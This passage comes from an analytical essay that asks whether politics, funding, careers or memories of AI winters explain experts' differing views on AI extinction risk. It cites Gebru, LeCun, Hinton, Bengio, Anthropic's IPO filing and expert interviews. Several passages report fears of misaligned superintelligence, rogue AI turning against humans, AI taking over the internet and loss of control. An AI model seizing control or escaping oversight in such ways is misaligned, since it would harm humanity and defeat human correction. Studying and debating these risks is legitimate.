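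O'Sullivan concedes that the rationalists' abstract reasoning clarified real questions about control, and that Bostrom organized scattered fears into a rigorous framework. He thinks that experts did not broadly agree the problem was urgent, and that the idea spread because effective altruists gave it money and access to government. The money may well have helped, but it could have helped a good argument spread as easily as a bad one.

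### Markets and nations

Critics have usually traced industry optimists' confidence to a faith in markets. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a doctrine in which technology is the main cause of social change and the best solution to any problem. The study links this to the "Californian Ideology" that two critics identified in the 1990s, a mixture of libertarian politics and hope that technology could bypass slow political institutions. Someone with this outlook might well resist the idea of a danger that only governments could contain. The study also notes that longtermism, with its focus on the distant future, can be a reason either to fear AGI or to hurry it along.

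*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how two essays, one of them by Altman, make AGI seem inevitable. Altman writes that after thousands of years of progress, people learned to "melt sand" and turn it into chips that can run AI. Starting the story with sand makes the decisions of particular companies and investors look like stages in a natural process that nobody chose or can reasonably oppose.

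Optimism about AI can also be national. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), point to a 2025 US executive order that presents AI as a race for global leadership, and O'Sullivan thinks such language makes it look patriotic to hurry toward a dangerous technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that Brazil's government treats AI as a condition of economic progress and China's treats it as a tool of state planning. Since governments with very different views of the free market want AI, belief in markets can't be the only ideology behind the enthusiasm. People can also want AI without dismissing the danger, and these studies of rhetoric don't show that ideology made the optimists dismiss it.

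### Turning the method on present-harms critics

Critics who focus on present harms have political and disciplinary commitments too. Bristow and colleagues trace this group to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society shapes science and technology. They find that the group's research expresses egalitarian values, giving priority to the people who bear the heaviest burdens, while research on uncontrollable AI expresses mainly utilitarian values. They suggest that differences in background and privilege may partly explain this contrast.

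Such commitments could lead someone to dismiss the risk of extinction. A scholar who has learned to ask who benefits from a technology will also ask who benefits from a prediction of extinction, and may stop once the answer is a rich company. A disaster that kills everyone also has little place in a theory about inequality. A critic could add that the dismissal serves this group's interests, since Bristow and colleagues report that the group fears work on extinction will take away money and attention. This is a fair use of ideology critique, but it is no stronger than the same argument against safety researchers.

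Gebru's own recollections suggest that her values may have shaped her view before she studied effective altruism. She says that when someone first described the movement to her, the idea of using data to decide where to give money immediately "rubbed me the wrong way" because it seemed abstract and remote from any actual community. She also found the argument about AI and extinction ridiculous when she first heard it, before she knew what longtermism was. But she was a specialist in the technology, and many of her colleagues at the time laughed at the same argument.

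Brennan applies ideology critique to Torres, who has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, end economic growth and seek "attunement to nature". Brennan thinks these policies would require far greater sacrifices from people alive today than anything longtermists propose, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. Torres may well have a strong ideology, but Torres also fears extinction, so that ideology can't explain a dismissal of extinction.

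### One study of three groups

Oldenburg and Papyshev come closest to an even-handed comparison. They examined one text from each of three groups. For people worried about extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025), by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For accelerationists they used Andreessen's manifesto, and for critical scholars the 2022 research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. They asked the same questions of each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses in that future, what role science and technology play, and how much control people have over the outcome.

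Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI's text describes a future in which a misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity. They think MIRI's remedy, an internationally controlled "off switch" for AI development, gives power to technical experts and central authorities. Andreessen promises endless growth through technology and free markets, and his heroes are people who build things. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this an "inherently left perspective" because it emphasizes inequality and the redistribution of power.

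Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that all three texts resemble each other, because each describes a future that is already fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI expects extinction unless AI development halts, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism, which seems too strong. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a determinist, and may be right. They also set out to investigate how the groups make the future seem inevitable, so it is less surprising that they found inevitability in all three texts.

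One text can't represent a whole group, and the study is, by its own description, a snapshot. The three texts also have different purposes. MIRI argues that AI will kill everyone, while DAIR's document is about how to conduct research fairly, including paying participants, so it is a poor source of reasons to doubt extinction. The study leaves out capability skeptics.

A deeper problem is that Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted the groups by what they think about risk and then described the politics of each. They can show that certain politics and beliefs occur together in these texts, but they can't say whether the politics produces the belief, because they didn't look for free-market enthusiasts or egalitarians who fear AI. They also admit they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers.

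Oldenburg and Papyshev have their own position, pragmatism, which holds that governments should watch what AI actually does and adjust their rules as they learn. They acknowledge the objection that people may get no second chance after losing control of an AI, but leave the question open. Their approach depends on the answer, because governments must survive their mistakes to learn from them.

### Which came first?

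If an ideology causes a belief, the ideology should usually come first, and people who lack it should hold the belief less often. As an explanation of fear, the TESCREAL bundle does not fit either expectation well. Andreessen belongs to it but isn't afraid, and Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two worried Turing laureates, did not belong to it before.

Bengio's case shows how easily cause and effect can be reversed. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a post in which Gebru said that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, after he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. If people are counted as part of the bundle because they worry about rogue AI, being part of it can't explain why they worry. Elsewhere, Gebru does suggest a cause, saying that Bengio changed after talking to Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind a 2023 letter calling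 for a pause in AI development. But Torres remembers that people in the longtermist community struggled for years to convince researchers like Hinton and Bengio, so something besides exposure to the movement must have changed. The obvious candidate is AI itself, which had improved enormously. Gebru also mentions that Bengio's brother holds the opposite view, so their shared upbringing evidently didn't determine what either of them believes.

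In Torres's own case, at least, fear of technology didn't depend on longtermism. Torres gave up the ideology after reading scholars from other traditions, finding its philosophical arguments weak, and studying utopian movements that had turned violent, but still expected technology to cause a catastrophe.

A few biographies can't settle what is typical. A researcher could ask students about their politics and their view of AI before they enter the field, then ask again several years later. If longtermism causes concern, students who start out as longtermists should become worried more often than classmates with the same training. If concern comes first, the worried students should be the ones who later take up longtermism, perhaps because they find colleagues there who share their fear. The researcher would also need to check whether students who arrive with egalitarian or free-market politics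 become more dismissive of extinction risk than their classmates, or whether students who are already dismissive pick up those politics from people who agree with them about AI.

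## Do careers and profits explain who dismisses the risk and who warns of it?

How people earn their living can affect what they believe about AI, just as their politics can. Commercial interest is the most obvious influence. Regulation costs money, so the head of a company that sells AI has a reason to hope the danger is small. Career interest can affect people who own no shares. A young researcher sees which papers journals accept and which projects funders support, and may come to find the kind of work they reward more convincing. Disciplinary identity can affect people even when no reward is involved, because those who have spent decades building something they are proud of don't like to hear that it might kill everyone.

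Each of these can also push someone toward alarm. A company can sell protection from a danger, or hope that new rules will hurt its rivals. A safety researcher's job depends on there being something to fear. And people who have devoted themselves to preventing a catastrophe may resist evidence that it isn't coming as stubbornly as engineers resist evidence of danger.

### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco is the usual example of an industry playing down a danger to protect its profits. In the 1950s, when researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies paid for science and publicity that made the question look unsettled. Other industries later did the same with acid rain and climate change. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* introduces a 2018 paper in which the institute's director, Seth Baum, asked whether the same could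 happen with superintelligence. Baum was looking for what he called politicized skepticism, meaning doubts that people voice for a purpose other than understanding the subject, such as avoiding regulation.

Baum found only hints of it. Most skepticism about superintelligence at the time looked to him like honest debate. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked the scholars who were worried. One skeptic who had quoted a comparison between Nick Bostrom and Donald Trump apologized. Baum thought some AI academics were playing down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered before when grand predictions failed. He also noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had dismissed the danger, but acknowledged that talk of Zuckerberg's business motives might be conjecture.

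Baum warned that a campaign of doubt could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. Scientists outside the tobacco industry studied the effects of smoking, whereas many AI experts build AI for a living, and nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. The same conditions would help a company that wanted to exaggerate the danger. Baum thought a company might do something similar by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible and keep regulators away, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

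A story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely retells in The Obsolete Newsletter, is more direct evidence of a commercial motive. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. So Zuckerberg had a business reason to want less talk of doom. But that doesn't show business shaped his beliefs, because someone who sincerely thinks a fear is silly also has a reason to keep it from leading to laws.

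### Company money in universities

Governments often turn to universities for independent advice, but many computer science professors have taken money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched for such funding among 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked first for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and then for any financial tie, including student fellowships, internships and consulting.

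| Professors | Tie | Number with the tie | Share of those with known finances | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Grant or award | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| All | Any financial tie | 125 | 84% | 47% |
| Authors of work on AI ethics | Grant or award | 19 | 58% | 39% |
| Authors of work on AI ethics | Any financial tie | 32 | 97% | 65% |

The last column gives minimums because it counts professors with unknown finances as having no tie. But it also counts a single internship decades ago as a tie.

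Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry but don't claim that the technology companies set out to corrupt anyone. The tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and no lawsuit has done the same for the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that influence doesn't require intent. Professors who need grants will adjust their questions to suit the funder, and years of friendly contact can make a funder's outlook seem natural. They also admit that the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

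We can learn little from these figures about who dismisses extinction risk, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't record what the professors believed. Almost every ethics author with known finances had some tie to the industry, so having a tie can't distinguish the industry's critics from its defenders.

Later studies counted researchers' ties to companies on a much larger scale. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author who worked for a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted only papers whose acknowledgments mention company funding, so its figures are lower. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of such papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%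 in 2022. These papers were also three times as likely to be among the most cited as papers with public or charitable funding. Company funding may bring a paper more citations, or companies may be good at finding researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

Money can bias research. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition studies that found fully industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. But they stress that having a conflict of interest doesn't mean acting on it. They suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after joining a company, which would be a much better test than counting affiliations.

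Readers often can't see authors' ties to industry. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), an article calling for more evidence before governments regulate AI had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research. In a neighboring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that 14% of authors had ties to Meta, and that there was little sign that authors with longer ties to industry were more likely to declare them.

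Companies can benefit from people's views without changing anyone's mind. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer told them that companies can simply support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". In that case, money would explain how often the public hears a view, but not why anyone holds it.

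### The incentives to warn

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, lists incentives to warn of AI risk in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He says companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs can use it to attract investors, by suggesting that a product powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also bring free publicity and let a company present itself as the safe alternative. Some people could build a business helping others comply with the new laws. Ng also describes a psychological trap in which people get attention for a mild warning, make a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

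Nearly everything on this list has a counterpart for skeptics. An executive who calls AI safe reassures customers, and a famous scientist who mocks warnings of doom gets interviews too. Someone who has called a fear ridiculous for ten years is also under pressure to stay consistent. Ng says openly that he strongly favors open source, meaning AI models that anyone can download and modify, which safety rules might restrict. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

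Lovely tested the claim that warning of extinction is good advertising for AI. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and if talk of extinction helped them, their heads should have been encouraging it. Lovely collected their public statements and found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he wasn't worried about human-level AI.

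This counts against the idea that the big technology companies invented the fear together. But a smaller company that makes only advanced AI might gain from a warning that would just embarrass Microsoft. People who suspect this motive usually point to Sam Altman. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. One of Lovely's readers replied that someone who had used fear to raise money, then dropped it when safety got in the way of profit, would behave in just this way. Lovely largely accepted that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015.

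Altman was warning of the risk again in September 2026, when OpenAI had far more to lose from a slowdown. His change of tone is not evidence for the cynic's theory if a cynic would explain any such change by saying it served some new purpose.

### Rules that hurt rivals

The more specific charge is that companies warn of extinction to achieve regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. In the classic version, established companies ask for strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply with them. In October 2023, Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). Around the same time, according to Futurism, Yann LeCun made the same charge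 against Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out that the company relied on open models. Rules against such models would have hurt his employer. Wei and colleagues include LeCun and Marc Andreessen among the people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

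The experts in Wei and colleagues' study mostly worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those experts thought the idea made no sense when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts didn't believe that industry had captured US policy. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen in private. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California safety bill in 2024.

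The case for regulatory capture looked stronger by July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for outside testing of the most powerful models. Their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, and startups generally don't. However, anyone who sincerely feared the technology would also want outsiders to test it, so we can't infer the motive from the request alone. The details of the plans may be better evidence. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, while Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. US officials had already intervened over his own company's models that summer.

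### A company that warns and profits

Anthropic's leaders sell AI and also say that it could destroy humanity. When the company applied in October 2026 to go public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

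The length of that section is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and lawyers would rather list too many than too few. Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words, even though its quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to humanity.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the filing also presented the share sale itself as a step toward reducing the danger. On this reasoning, making Anthropic richer also makes the world safer, which is a convenient belief for its owners. So profit may help explain why Anthropic's leaders think that people who fear AI should build it. It explains their fear much less well, since Amodei was already debating the danger in 2013.

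Amodei's tone hasn't simply followed Anthropic's growth, either. Lovely noticed in 2024 that Amodei had begun to emphasize AI's benefits as the company grew, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer. But in September 2026, with the share sale approaching, he warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Someone who thinks warnings are advertising will find the timing suspicious. LeCun, a critic of Anthropic, thinks such talk is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither view comes with figures on how customers or investors responded.

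### Hinton leaves Google

A change of job is a better test, because the person stays the same while the interest changes. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, at 75. He had changed his mind about AI before he left, so his salary hadn't prevented him from doing so. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Lazarus (2023), he said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the machines he was working on. Then a Google language model called PaLM explained why a joke was funny. This shocked him, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind and might replace us.

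Working for Google did affect what he said in public. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business and that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He told Lazarus that employees censor themselves even when nobody tells them what to say. If he is right, outsiders can't conclude much from the silence of people who still work at these companies.

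He had other reasons for leaving, too. Technical work had become harder at his age, and he thought his praise of Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He was also unusually free to speak, because he had sold a company to Google for $44 million and won the highest prize in his field. A 30-year-old with a mortgage and the same fears might well have kept quiet. Hinton's history is good evidence that his fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right, since he might have read too much into a joke.

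### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun's opinion stayed the same after he left Meta. He was one of the researchers Zuckerberg brought to the 2014 meeting with Musk. Shortly before he left Meta, he accused Anthropic of using a cyberattack to frighten lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In October 2026, after he had left, he said he didn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). So he was unworried for years before he had the company that Alexander cites against him.

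If Meta's money had been the main cause of Yann LeCun's calm about AI risk, he might have become more worried after leaving, but his new company also gives him a reason to be skeptical. AMI Labs builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) describes him warning that the big AI laboratories could be in a bubble while he raised $1 billion for his own approach. Investors who expect language models to become superintelligent soon have little reason to back him, so he has an interest in doubting his rivals' technology. His earlier interest in opposing rules on open models also favored skepticism, so we can't tell from his unchanged views whether either interest influenced him.

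Still, his new financial interest doesn't require him to be calm about AI risk. He could also attract money by calling language models dangerous and his own systems safe, as Ng's list suggests. And since he left Meta to build world models, his doubts about language models probably led him to start the company rather than the other way around.

LeCun's explanation of his opponents has changed more than his opinion of AI. In 2023 he said they were trying to capture regulators. In 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and that effective altruists in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". Calling someone deluded concedes that they mean what they say, though they may still lobby for advantage. Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that some staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their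 work could cause serious harm. People who were only trying to sell something would be unlikely to do either.

Hinton and LeCun each spent about a decade at a large technology company, yet they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not join one and agrees with Hinton. Three people are too few to measure how much employers matter.

### Who gets noticed

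Famous cases can mislead, because reporters choose them for being surprising. Reporters cover a researcher who resigns in alarm, as Jacob Coxon did, but not someone who leaves an AI company unworried. Lovely remarks that executives who warn against their own product have received far more attention than those who call it safe. Anyone who judges from the headlines will overestimate how many insiders are afraid, and perhaps also how many executives use fear to sell.

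Executives' public statements may also differ from what they think. Lovely reports that, according to several sources, Google's co-founder Larry Page believes AI could kill everyone but doesn't much mind, because he sees superintelligence as the next step in evolution. Page seems to have said this only in private. An employee at one of the leading AI companies told Lovely that the people who talk about extinction usually mean it.

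People also choose their work partly based on what they already believe. Someone who fears AI may look for a job in safety research, while someone who finds the fear absurd may prefer to work on making models more capable. Safety researchers would then be more worried than other AI researchers even if their jobs had no effect on their beliefs.

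## Do memories of AI winters explain veteran researchers' skepticism?

Older AI researchers have heard large claims about AI before, which gives them a reason to distrust such claims that has nothing to do with who pays them now. In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any human job in an organization in "much less than 25 years". They couldn't, and many of the governments and companies that paid for AI research eventually lost patience.

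According to the winter hypothesis, researchers who lived through such disappointments learned to discount any claim that AI will soon change everything. Someone who says AI will kill everyone credits it with at least as much power as Simon did, so veterans would discount that claim too.

### What the veterans remember

An early disappointment involved neural networks, the method behind today's AI. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt designed the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize images. As the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), a crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 weights, and training adjusted each weight until the machine's answers fitted the examples. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one such layer could recognize only a very limited range of patterns. Extra layers would remove the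 limits, but researchers then had to work out how to adjust all the weights. Mainstream AI dropped neural networks and focused on symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules of logic to facts that people wrote down.

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In the usual story, the report ended British support for AI, made American funders ask harder questions and brought on a first AI winter that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh, and that it is unclear whether the report had much effect abroad. American laboratories did lose some freedom, but this was because Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's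 research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Meanwhile, membership of the main American group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

Haigh suspects that any shortage of money hurt a few elite laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The story of a first winter has persisted, and *AI winter*, a Wikipedia article archived in 2014, describes Minsky and Roger Schank as researchers who had "survived" that winter.

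Nobody disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its history. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules collected from specialists. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. At the end of 1987, the Pentagon's research agency gave up its main attempt to build a self-driving vehicle. Drew McDermott of Yale had warned a 1984 conference that excessive hopes could lead to a backlash in which nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Haigh says the slump lasted two decades, and no one won a Turing Award for AI between 1995 and 2010.

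If Haigh is right about the 1970s, many researchers from that time remember a growing field, so age is a poor measure of who lived through a winter. People can also learn the lesson secondhand, from teachers or history. Haigh studied computer science during the slump of the early 1990s and is wary of today's claims. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that calling large language models artificial intelligence leads customers to expect abilities the models lack.

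### Why neural networks lost, then won

The Perceptron dispute is also a good example of explaining a scientific argument's winners and losers by the same causes. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) asked why researchers took Minsky and Papert's proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks altogether. Olazaran argues that people could reasonably have interpreted the proofs in other ways, and that the pessimistic interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own leaders and its own way of distributing money, and was gaining legitimacy as the right approach. His doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran-Rodriguez, 1991), describes how the controversy closed in the late 1960s and reopened 20 years later. Olazaran adds that people rewrote the official history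 of the dispute after neural networks revived.

Olazaran looks at money and authority as well as argument, whichever side is ahead. This approach avoids both the story a historian might have told in 1975, that symbolic AI won on the evidence and Rosenblatt's remaining supporters were just being loyal, and the story that is tempting today, that the neural network researchers were simply right and their opponents were protecting their grants. Evidence still matters in such an account. Neural networks came back after researchers showed in 1986 how to train several layers, and they took over much later, when there was enough computing power and data.

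The same history shows that a sensible lesson from past failure can be wrong. In 1983, Elaine Rich's textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. That view was common in the field at the time, but it poorly predicted the next 40 years.

### What researchers said about the danger

The document that best fits the winter hypothesis comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008, toward the end of the long slump. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, its members included Margaret Boden, who had been writing about AI since the 1970s, and Andrew Ng, then in his early thirties. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that it was skeptical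 overall about runaway self-improvement and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Its members suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman also wrote that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace" given earlier hopes.

Horvitz and Selman cited AI's slow progress to explain why the field was in a different position from genetics in 1975, when biologists met to discuss the urgent risks of modifying DNA. The report doesn't say that disappointment made the panel calm. Slow progress is a good reason to feel less urgency, whether or not the person giving it has lost research funding.

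Another AAAI panel, which reported in March 2025, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. So doubts about the leading method were still common long after the winter had ended. But we can't tell from this overall figure whether people who had lived through the winter had more doubts than those who hadn't. Someone can also expect AGI to need new methods and still think it dangerous.

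Individual researchers explained their views at greater length to Alexander Kruel, who began emailing them questions about AI risk in 2011 and posted the answers on LessWrong. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people he interviewed. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, the computer scientist David Plaisted's answer supports the winter hypothesis. He said human-level AI always seems to come later than people expect. He was surprised that others weren't more concerned about the dangers, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems in AI looked so hard at the time. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen took a similar lesson from "sixty years of AI", saying that specialized abilities are easy to build and general ones are hard. He put the chance of extinction "near zero".

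Other researchers were just as calm but expected far more of AI. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, thought there was an even chance that machines could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He gave a 90% chance that such an AI could make itself vastly superhuman within five years, yet a 0.01% chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction this century. J. Storrs Hall gave even odds that AI would be as good as humans at science and programming by 2030, and he also thought extinction unlikely. A habit of discounting big claims about AI can't explain these answers, because both men accepted big claims about what AI would be able to do.

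William Uther wrote that "AI is HARD", but said he had learned this from mathematical theories of ideal AI, not from the field's history. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s, also gave reasons that don't depend on past failures. AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Ernie Davis* lists his disagreements with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The disagreements are about whether greater intelligence brings greater power, how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off, and how hard it would be to give an AI safe ethical principles.

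These interviews are weak evidence about causes. Kruel asked for probabilities and opinions, not career histories, and people don't always know why they believe something. Some LessWrong readers also thought his questions were loaded. Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never replied.

### Veterans who are alarmed

Some of the most prominent people warning about AI are veterans, which would be surprising if living through a winter made researchers dismiss the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them. Russell, who also warns that people could lose control of AI, was a young professor when expert systems collapsed. Some skeptics are too young to remember any of this. Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, was born in 1982.

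Memories of the winter also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio began their public warnings in 2023, since they had the same memories in 2022. The winter might still have delayed their alarm, or they might have learned a different lesson from it. A researcher who watched the leaders of the field dismiss neural networks could easily conclude that experts are too quick to say what AI will never do.

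Perhaps it matters more whether a researcher's own method won. People whose method lost have a motive to belittle its replacement, while those who built the winning method may be more willing to believe in its power. Hinton and Bengio fit this idea. So does Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, who built robots on different principles and has long dismissed fears of a takeover. But Yann LeCun's method won too, and he isn't worried. Russell is alarmed, though he made his name with other methods, and only one of the 27 chapters in the 1995 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig covered neural networks.

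Hinton and LeCun disagree about what today's language models can lead to, which helps explain why only Hinton is alarmed. The AI winter can't have caused their disagreement, since both lived through it.

Veterans also draw different conclusions from the field's bad record of prediction. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that "Nobody has a crystal ball", and concluded that governments should guard against the worst cases, including AI that turns against humans. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he suggests that experts judge each of the events that could lead to a catastrophe instead of trying to predict the catastrophe directly. Plaisted had also noticed that forecasts of AI tend to be wrong, but he took this as a reason not to worry yet.

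Surveys that compare junior and senior researchers can't separate the effect of remembering an AI winter from the other effects of age. A better test would compare researchers of the same age in different countries. According to Haigh, AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the winter made researchers skeptical of AI risk, South Koreans who started their careers then should be less skeptical than Americans who started at the same time.

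### Surprise as a cause of concern

People who worry about AI may have been shaped by the opposite experience of having once underrated it. About five years after the 2009 report, Selman said in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds and now thought progress was speeding up dramatically. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear after more than 50 years of work. Earlier robots could plan and reason, but only if someone gave them a description of the world. Selman noted that the field hadn't predicted this success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

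He didn't say how many people had changed their minds, and he thought they still disagreed about what to do. But if he is right, the field's skepticism wasn't very firm, since researchers who had lived through the slump began to revise their views within a few years of seeing better results.

The same surprise can also lead one person to change careers but not a colleague. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Robert Trager recalls that the win greatly affected him and his fellow political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe immediately switched to research on AI and urged Trager to do the same, but Trager, who now works on AI governance at Oxford, wasn't convinced at the time.

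It can be more upsetting when one's own forecast fails. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter believed for decades that machines able to rival human thought were very far off. In 2023, he said that watching this belief collapse had been traumatic and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. Hinton had a similar experience when a language model shocked him by explaining a joke.

A skeptic could use these stories to dismiss the fear, just as a worried person might use the AI winters to dismiss the doubt. Someone surprised in this way may overreact and decide that nothing is beyond AI. But a failed forecast should change anyone's mind to some extent, and we can't tell from the experience alone whether they went too far. Surprise also can't explain everyone's concern. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence more than ten years before AlphaGo, and LeCun has watched his own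 method succeed without becoming afraid of it.

### How the doubts have held up

Many of the skeptics' predictions about what AI could do have failed. In his talk, Selman still listed common sense as an important unknown. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, where a machine has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. By 2026, language models could answer such questions easily, and they could also write complex software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Peter Bentley, another of Kruel's interviewees, had wished that researchers were on track to create something as clever as a frog. Cohen had said that human-level general reasoning was "well beyond our grasp", a claim that would be very hard to defend now.

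Cohen also expected that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. Language models have taken years, enormous spending and a great deal of human work to improve, so this prediction hasn't closely matched events either.

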